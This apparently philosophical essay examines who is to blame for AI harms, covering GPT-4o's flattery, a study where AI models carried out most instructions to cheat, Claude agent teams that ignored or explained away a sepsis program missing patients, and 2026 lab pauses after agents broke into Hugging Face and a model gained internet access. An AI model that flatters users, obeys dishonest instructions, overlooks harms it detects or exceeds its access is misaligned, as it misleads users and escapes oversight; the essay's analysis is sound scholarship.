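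People could foresee the kind of harm the toads might do, even though nobody chose their longer legs and hardly anyone could have predicted them. Rabbits that a landowner released in 1859 had already overrun much of the country, and the entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toad might become as great a pest. The government briefly banned further releases, then allowed them again. The people who released the toads had less excuse than the landowner, because they knew what had happened with the rabbits.

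Blame for an AI's behavior depends partly on who made the later choices. When OpenAI updates a chatbot in response to users' ratings, it decides to release each new version, so nobody needs to trace blame to the original model. Blame is harder to assign with open models. Suppose a stranger takes one of the 146 descendants of IBM's model on Hugging Face and trains it to keep lonely people online. IBM could have foreseen misuse in general, but the stranger is more to blame because the stranger's decision produced the trait. If agents copy and alter themselves without anyone deciding, blame can only go back to whoever released them. That person had more reason to be cautious, because nobody would be able to correct a mistake later.

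A product may also acquire a trait because of its competitors. If a rival's chatbot gets millions of people used to praise, they may rate a franker assistant poorly, and its maker's next model may flatter them as a result. The maker did not create this taste, but it controls how much weight the ratings get in training, as well as the model's release.

Each episode makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance. In April 2025, OpenAI could say with some justification that it had not known its changes would combine to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. A company that trains on user approval can hardly claim to be unaware of that risk now. Selection might still produce something entirely new, as it did with the toads' legs, and a developer could be excused for not predicting that particular trait. But a developer whose methods have repeatedly produced surprises knows this can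 happen, and has no excuse for not watching for more.

### Opacity as cover

People can also benefit from not knowing exactly what a machine will do for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without telling it to. They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls each and paid them according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

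| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| The participant told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| The participant chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In another experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could decide whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

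Someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" can hardly overlook the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can cause the same lie without putting it into words. Köbis and colleagues think that this deniability makes cheating morally easier. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. They also used a strict standard, counting anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as a cheat. Some of these people may have wanted to cheat only a little, or may not have considered it cheating at all. Still, the drop in honesty of 60 percentage points compared with people who had to spell out the rule is large.

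The participants who gave instructions in ordinary language were about as honest as those who wrote rules, and in the die-roll task they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. But the machines were more likely to obey. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about taxes, the AI models carried out about 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, although refusing cost them money. An employer who replaces an employee with a machine may lose someone who would have refused. Explicitly forbidding the specific lie prevented more cheating than a general reminder about honesty. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

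These results make "we could not have known" a weaker excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that someone who deliberately sets up a machine to do wrong is still indirectly to blame. Their argument covers deliberate wrongdoing, but many people who turned the dial may simply have avoided thinking about how the machine would make its profit. If so, they resemble the person who never reads the caution sign above the button. Their ignorance excuses little, because they could have given a precise instruction or asked what the dial did.

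A company that trains a model to maximise engagement, without saying which means are off limits, is giving a similarly vague instruction. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". In 2024 the US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, accusing it of helping landlords to fix prices. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Applying the same idea to training goals could mean requiring developers to write down in advance which ways of reaching a goal they would not accept, and to test for them.

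In another experiment, participants saw what several agents had reported in the past and chose one to report for them, without giving it any instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest one if it was a machine. Nobody had told these agents to lie, but the participants had seen their records before choosing.

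## Who is responsible when many small choices produce the outcome?

Each participant in the die-roll experiments made a choice and could see whom it benefited. GPT-4o's flattery came from the choices of engineers, testers, managers and millions of users, and most of these choices looked harmless on their own. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible".

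The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because there were many and most did not concern patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, since each mistake might have been harmless without the others.

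Some philosophers work out what each person contributed. Others blame the organisation, hold everyone involved responsible, or ask what each person should do to prevent the next harm.

### What each person contributed

*Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses an example from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a chemical into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so each person can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned even without their dose. If that were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for poisoning the lake.

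Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), avoid this result. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they were capable of planning and of telling right from wrong, if their conduct was a cause of the outcome, and if they had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing to it. A sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess she makes, and a bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that he could have stopped only by risking his life. Under their test for causation, which comes from legal theory, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome. Any two doses were enough to poison the lake, but one alone was not, so each of the three people caused the poisoning.

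Suppose that five reviewers at an AI company vote on releasing a model. The release needs three votes and gets five. Each vote was a necessary part of some group of three that was enough for release, and each reviewer could have voted no. So all five are responsible for the release, although none of them could have stopped it alone. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), an earlier draft of their theory, gives the example of two snipers who shoot the same victim. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, because the second was determined to shoot, but the first could have avoided being one of the killers.

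These conditions show who bears some responsibility but not how much. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a formula for that:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's choice. If the reviewers vote 5 to 0, two others would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter could block the release, so k is 2 and each reviewer has a degree of 1/3. If they vote 3 to 2, each supporter could have blocked it, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1, while the two opponents have a degree of 0. The degrees measure how close each person came to being decisive, not their share of a fixed amount of blame, so they don't have to add up to 1.

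The formula assigns much more responsibility to a company than to each of its users. Suppose a million people approve of a chatbot's flattery, and 600,000 approvals would have been enough to keep it. Then 400,000 others would have to change their minds before one user's approval mattered, so each user's degree of responsibility is about one in 400,000. A manager who could have removed the ratings from training on her own authority has a degree of 1.

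Under this formula, however, extra supporters lower everyone's degree of responsibility. A manager could reduce her responsibility for a release by asking more colleagues to approve it, without acting any better. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers want low degrees in a machine, because then no single faulty part can change the result. But in a release decision, low degrees mean that no single doubter can stop the launch. If the company required a unanimous vote, each of the five supporters would have a degree of 1 again.

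The result also depends on who is included in the calculation. If an executive could have vetoed the release, counting only the reviewers leaves out someone whose degree of responsibility is 1. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this dependence an advantage because it makes people argue about which description of the world is accurate.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one rifle has a live bullet but not which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a reviewer who expects a unanimous vote and sees a 10% chance that the model is harmful has a degree of blame of 1/30 if it turns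 out to be harmful. If she skipped a routine test that would have revealed the harm, one can argue for using the beliefs she should have had, which would raise her degree of blame to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice open. They also say that their definitions ignore people's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter for moral blame, so the numbers are better for comparing people's influence than for judging them.

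Even a careful account of individual responsibility can leave no one responsible for some outcomes. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where, and then go to different places. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. In another of their examples, a hiring committee splits evenly between Alice, Ben and Charlie until the chair picks Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the committee's hiring someone in that field but not for its hiring a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

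Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, unless one person can force any outcome, a procedure will allow either voids, where nobody is responsible, or cases in which different people are responsible for different features of the result. They prefer the latter, since a void would let negligent managers escape responsibility. This seems right for AI too. The engineers who added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training may be responsible for its sycophancy, and the managers who approved the launch may be responsible for its release to the public. However, the proof assumes that everyone's choices together completely determine the outcome, which people who train large models can't rely on. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes the same simplification in Braham and van Hees's earlier work.

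### The company itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from its members'. Suppose a company releases a model only if it has passed its safety tests and has adequate human oversight, and three reviewers disagree about whether a model meets these conditions.

| Reviewer | Did it pass the tests? | Is oversight adequate? | Should the company release it? |
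|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Mei | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote on each condition separately, both pass and the company releases the model. If they vote on the release itself, they reject it. Only Ana believes that the model meets both conditions, but the first procedure makes that the committee's official view.

In Pettit's own example, three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device by voting on three separate questions. Their combined votes approve the sacrifice, though all three oppose it. Pettit concludes that if the workers' families consider the sacrifice unfair, they can blame only the group, since each worker was against it and may not have foreseen how the procedure would work.

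Braham and van Hees reply that a worker could have prevented the result by voting against his own opinion on one of the questions. That is acceptable in some votes, but a safety reviewer should not lie about whether a model passed its tests. Omar and Mei could have done better by saying that they opposed the release and asking for a vote on it. Whoever designed the procedure could also have noticed the problem. So even when a group holds a view that most of its members reject, the members may still be to blame.

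List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, holds that a group is a fitting target of blame only if, besides having a view of its own, it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. OpenAI plausibly meets these conditions, because it has a written standard for its models' behaviour, receives test results and can withhold a release. Pedestrians who cause a stampede by chance do not meet them, and List thinks there may be nobody to blame in such a case, as in a natural disaster.

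A market resembles the pedestrians more than the company. Buyers and sellers together determine which chatbots survive, but they have no procedure for considering whether the result is acceptable. An industry can fall in between. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes diffuse collectives from "teleological" ones, whose members pursue a common goal, and from collectives that are agents. AI companies that only compete with one another are a diffuse collective. If they lobby together against a law, they share a goal, but they would become an agent only if they created a body that could decide for all of them. So a company that attributes its product's flaws to "the market" has not identified anyone else who could be to blame.

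List's main example of a blameworthy group is Townsend Thoresen, whose ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no court held anyone responsible in proportion to the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible. He accepts that our wish to blame someone doesn't prove that the company is a fitting target, so he sets out the conditions for holding a group responsible.

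The ferry case also shows the danger of blaming only the company. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains of the company's ships had asked for warning lights, but managers had dismissed the idea. Someone who blames only the company may never ask who those managers were. A fine also falls partly on shareholders and employees who had nothing to do with the decision. Pettit has the opposite worry: if groups can never be responsible, people will organise their work so that nobody is. It seems best to blame the company as well as the individuals at fault.

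### Everyone in the network

Luciano Floridi is interested in harms that arise even though nobody's contribution was faulty. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), he argues that many acts, each too small to matter morally, can add up to something that does. His examples are mostly of good outcomes, such as a charity credit card from Britain's Co-operative Bank. The bank gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 customers spent, plus a little for each new account. Few people would call such a customer generous, but the cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Harm can build up in the same way, as it did when OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial.

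Knowledge can also be spread across people. Floridi imagines one person who knows that a car is either in the garage or with Jill, and another who knows only that it is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car unless they talk. Similarly, a tester might notice that a model behaves slightly oddly, while an engineer knows that users' ratings now count for more. By talking, they might discover a problem that neither would find alone.

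Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, borrows a remedy from the training of neural networks. During training, a procedure passes information about an error back through the network and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. Similarly, after a harm, investigators would identify everyone who contributed and treat each of them as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Anyone who can show they were not involved would be exempt. Investigators would then change the rules or incentives and repeat the process until the result is acceptable. If everyone knows this beforehand, Floridi expects them to restrain one another.

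He illustrates the idea with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three riders fully responsible when a third joined a pair, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. A similar 1931 case concerned boats on the river Merwede, where at most three could moor abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily move.

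In both rulings, responsibility depended on the ability to correct the problem, a narrower principle than Floridi's default. A cyclist who stays in a row of three when she could drop back is also at fault in the ordinary sense. Floridi does allow responsibility to vary with people's ability to avoid the outcome. Without that adjustment, everyone who had given a flattering ChatGPT reply a thumbs-up would start out as responsible for the model's flattery as the head of ChatGPT.

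This kind of responsibility is probably not blame. Floridi calls the people in the network "blameable", but he also says that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish anyone. If blame requires control and knowledge, a responsibility that ignores both is not blame. It makes more sense to say that these people are accountable for the result and have a duty to help correct it, even if they are not to blame. An investigator can therefore question everyone who worked on a harmful model without accusing any of them.

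Floridi admits that his scheme might make people too cautious. Prudent people may leave a project, while reckless ones stay and rely on the others' care. He also accepts that a successful executive can oppose a bad policy more easily than a young employee. These are good reasons not to treat everyone equally for long.

### Duties that depend on position

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a way to distinguish between people without first deciding who is to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't afford anything near her work, so she buys a car, which leaves her without enough money for the deposit on a new flat. The landlords and letting agents treat her decently and obey the law, yet she may end up homeless. Young calls this structural injustice,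 in which many people follow accepted rules and together expose others to serious harm.

Young thinks that everyone who takes part in the housing market shares a forward-looking duty to join with others in changing the process, but she does not think they are all to blame for Sandy's situation. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it (privilege), their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together (collective ability).

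Young was writing about housing and clothing factories, but her criteria also suit a market that rewards AI for pleasing people. Developers have the most direct power, since they choose the training signals, and many of them are very well paid. They should find out how their products affect users and change the signals when the results are bad. Investors gain from growth and can ask a company how its users are faring as well as how many it has. Regulators gain much less from a popular chatbot and can change the rules for every company at once, which matters when no company wants to change first.

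Such duties take continuing work. Van de Poel and Sand cite the political theorist Robert Goodin, who says that being responsible for a result means making sure that some process will bring it about, checking that the process still works, and changing it if it doesn't. They add that people can take responsibility for something they do not yet control and gain control as a result. OpenAI could not reliably detect sycophancy before a launch in April 2025, but once it promised to test for sycophancy, it had to develop a way to do so.

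Users' responsibility is the hardest to judge. Edward Lee partly blames Facebook's users for what it became, since they were unwilling to pay for something different. That unwillingness is a plausible cause but a weak reason to blame them. One person's willingness to pay would not have changed Facebook, and Facebook did not offer a subscription without advertisements until 2023, in Europe. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer also has little idea how the company will use the rating. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, a user is responsible only if they had a reasonable alternative, and someone whose colleagues or relatives all use the same service may not have one.

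Users have some duties by Young's criteria. They have a strong interest in change, since the chatbot flatters them, and they sometimes have power as a group. When many of them complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it friendlier within months. The same people could have demanded honest answers. But a teacher who organises parents against a manipulative chatbot can do far more than a lonely teenager who depends on one, and it would be cruel to tell the teenager that he shares the blame.

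The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects to separating such duties from blame. She argues that people who have a duty to change a harmful process and do nothing for years are to blame for that failure, since otherwise they could put off the duty forever. Young thought that blame makes people defensive and hinders cooperation, though she accepted it for those who directly do wrong. Young may be right about ordinary users, who can reasonably disagree about how much to do. Nussbaum's objection applies much more strongly to a company that knows its training rewards flattery, can change it and keeps postponing the work.

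### Teams of AI agents

Work can also be divided among AI agents until none of them checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. All the agents were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made sure no program could do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

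Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with two other models, and 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often. When they did notice that it was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore this, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

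The researchers estimate that most of the gap between single agents and teams is accounted for by whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. After adjusting for these behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The estimate depends on labels by another Claude model, which had access to each run's outcome but had to support its labels with quotations. The explanation also worked less well on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. Teams again did worse, but by only 3 points with Mythos Preview, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

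The most successful remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole program's safety and who could change any file. In the sepsis task, teams with both caught a share of cases 32 percentage points higher than ordinary teams did. A safety lead alone raised the share by 26 points, though not reliably for every model. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety.

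That last result comes from AI agents and is not evidence about people, so it doesn't count against Floridi's proposal to hold everybody fully responsible. Developers train these agents to stick to the task they are given, so an agent that ignores a fault elsewhere may be following instructions. It also doesn't worry about looking foolish or losing its job. The lead agent could just edit the files, whereas a human safety officer may have to argue with an executive who wants to launch.

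Evidence on whether people help less when others are present is mixed. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of students who thought that only they could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could also hear. But a later study of security-camera footage of real public conflicts in three countries found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present.

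The result is more directly useful for teams of AI agents. It doesn't make sense to blame today's agents, so the person who divides the work among them is responsible for how it is divided. Anyone who builds such a team for a hospital can now foresee that every agent may do its own part well while none checks whether the program misses sick patients. Appointing a safety lead takes a few lines of instructions, but someone still has to test whether it works.

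## Does competitive pressure excuse the developers?

Managers at AI companies can object that they don't have time to test a team of AI agents before a hospital relies on it. If their company slows down, they can argue, a less careful one will take its customers and researchers, and the same dangerous systems will arrive anyway. Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

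The excuse combines two claims: that restraint would hurt the developer a lot, and that it would change nothing for anyone else. Both can be true. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell cigarettes to children loses the sale, and the children may buy them next door. But evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

### Two laboratories

Suppose that two laboratories each decide whether to work carefully or fast. The numbers show how good each result is for the laboratories themselves.

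| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A gains a point by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dafoe's account of competition between societies has much the same structure.

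The game shows that a laboratory does worse by exercising restraint, but not that its restraint has no effect. If A becomes careful while B stays fast, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 4. These payoffs don't measure effects on the public. Whether people are safer with one careful laboratory than with none depends on other facts, such as whether B would slow down once nobody was close behind it.

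Real companies also compete again with every new model. Suppose each laboratory stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A laboratory that rushes first gains one point now and loses two points in every later round. If p is the chance, each time, that there will be another round, it can expect p/(1 − p) later rounds. Staying careful is at least as good as rushing if 2p/(1 − p) is at least 1, so p must be at least one in three. This holds only if each laboratory can see whether the other is rushing and no single round settles everything. An executive who thinks the first company to build superintelligence wins for good expects no later rounds, and so doesn't have this reason to stay careful.

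The numbers also depend on what the laboratories want. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If they mean it, being the only fast laboratory is worth much less to them, say 2 instead of 4. A laboratory that expects its rival to be careful then does best by being careful too, and would rush only if it distrusted the rival. Companies in that position need evidence that the others will be careful, rather than someone to force them.

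### What one laboratory controls

A laboratory can't make its rivals careful on its own, but it does control how fast it works, what it asks of lawmakers and what it offers those rivals.

A company that lobbies against safety rules can't blame its haste entirely on the lack of rules. Brockman was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political fund founded in 2025 that campaigns for lighter regulation of AI. He may have changed his mind since, or may have wanted one national law instead of fifty state laws, but he had more influence on AI regulation than most people in the industry.

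A company loses very little by promising to stop at some limit if its named competitors do too, even if they refuse. Competition law is an obstacle to such agreements, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He therefore divides his plan into steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access whether or not anyone else did, while limits on the pace of progress would need the whole industry, and eventually other countries. OpenAI has since offered to work on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

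### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

In the best-known example from his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It," the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits later have doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans apiece. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole, so each bandit has done a lunch's worth of harm. Similarly, if several companies each bring a dangerous technology forward by a week or two, none of them can disregard its share because it is small.

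The case is harder when another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who stays at home, because the villagers lose the same beans either way. Glover did not think this reasoning always fails, but he thought people who rely on it tend to overlook side effects, such as how one person's decision to refuse or take part can make it easier for others to do the same.

Leading AI companies are also harder to replace than bandits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that holds back slows the field at least until the runner-up catches up. That may take only a few months, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, so even a few months could help. Under the formula for degrees of responsibility, others' willingness to do the same thing reduces a contributor's responsibility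 but never to zero.

### Excuses, justifications and duress

In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act, which means accepting responsibility but denying that the act was wrong, from excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but denying full responsibility. "We had no choice" is an excuse, and "better us than somebody worse" is a justification. Developers tend to use both, although the two are hard to reconcile. A company with enough influence to make the whole industry safer can hardly be powerless over its own pace. It might be able to spread good habits without being able to stop the race, but then it should say which decisions its competitors really forced on it.

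The closest legal model for "we had no choice" is duress. English courts excuse some crimes committed under a threat of death or serious injury, if a reasonable person would also have given in. A threat to property or income is not enough, and no threat excuses murder. AI companies risk losing customers, investors and perhaps the whole business. Moral duress can be looser than the legal kind, so this pressure might excuse rushing out a fairly harmless product. It excuses less as the possible harm grows. Few people would forgive a drug company for skipping safety trials because a competitor was about to launch, and AI companies describe the possible harm from their technology as humanity losing control of its future.

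Whether competition excuses a developer also depends on how much a precaution would have set it back. Competition is a poor explanation for OpenAI's failure to test GPT-4o for flattery, since the company would hardly have lost its lead by running such a test.

People can also lose the defence of duress by exposing themselves to the threat. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords held that someone who voluntarily associates with violent criminals cannot plead duress if he should have foreseen that they might threaten him. By the same reasoning, a company that starts or intensifies a race can't use the race as an excuse. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a competitive race without time for safety precautions, so the company foresaw the danger. But it presented ChatGPT as a research preview when it launched it in November 2022, and seems not to have expected the scramble that followed. Its partner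 Microsoft has less of an excuse. When it launched its own chatbot three months later, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google: "I want people to know that we made them dance."

Anthropic has a better claim that others pushed it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT. This is some evidence for the replacement excuse, because Anthropic's restraint seems to have delayed popular chatbots by months at most. But the company's position has since changed. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race while calling for a slowdown.

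Almost every developer can name a rival that moved first. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. So asking whether a company faced competition is less useful than asking whether it went faster than keeping up required.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. It also turned some protections, including a demanding security standard for model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had, and promised to match competitors' measures that worked better and cost about the same. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral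 commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Time also reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Tying promises to what rivals do is a sensible response to the two-laboratory game, and more believable than a promise to stop whatever the consequences. But a company that judges for itself whether it is leading can usually find a rival close behind.

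Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause covered only some of its training. Anthropic, which had stopped promising to pause training, did not follow. The Next Web reports that days earlier Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. Altman and Brockman later wrote that this second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

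OpenAI was twice the lone careful laboratory, for about 25 days in all. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the company had unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones, one of which had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks and remain at the front.

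The pauses may have been brief because the competition continued, as a sceptic would say. Their length alone doesn't prove this, since OpenAI may have needed only eleven days to cut its training off from the live internet. Anthropic's conduct in November is better evidence. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. He apparently thinks a company acting alone can wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long as he would require of everyone.

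Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem to mind, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay could hurt the company in the long term.

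These cases suggest that a leading developer has weeks or months of slack, so competitive pressure is a poor excuse for refusing a short delay. It is a much better excuse for refusing to stop for years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would still have American companies pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that they are serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about whether a rival would see a pause as an invitation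 to negotiate or as a chance to overtake, and the pauses of 2026 were too short to settle that.

### Offers to coordinate

In November the companies' offers to one another became more specific. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on developers' models, with each developer promising not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Altman and Brockman backed the idea a few days later. Constantin observes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, each laboratory in the two-player game has little reason to trust the other.

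Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offering to collaborate. He also thought loss was a flawed basis for limits because it doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning, companies could game it, and capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His objections are reasonable, though a company looking for an excuse could keep repeating them indefinitely. But the exchange took less than two weeks and needed no treaty, so competitors can do more to reassure one another than they usually do.

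Altman and Brockman see competition as a danger, but in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they also credit it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. This is a fair reason to be wary of any agreement among a few large companies, but it also means that they partly endorse the pressure they say they need help to resist. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) responds to Altman's worries with "If only there was someone who could do something about it," implying that Altman himself could act.

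Some employees also doubt that competition leaves their leaders no choice. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and researchers told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Some thought that companies should stop training new models altogether. Mills's sources are anonymous, and unhappy employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so their number doesn't show how common the view is. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Employees evidently feel competitive pressure too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff of those companies asked Washington in July to help build a plan for slowing down, which suggests they doubt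 that their employers could solve the problem alone.

The companies can no longer plead ignorance. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Better us than somebody worse

The developers' best defence is a justification. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought it mattered that George would be acting against his deepest commitments. Still, many people would find it hard to condemn George if he took the job and slowed the work.

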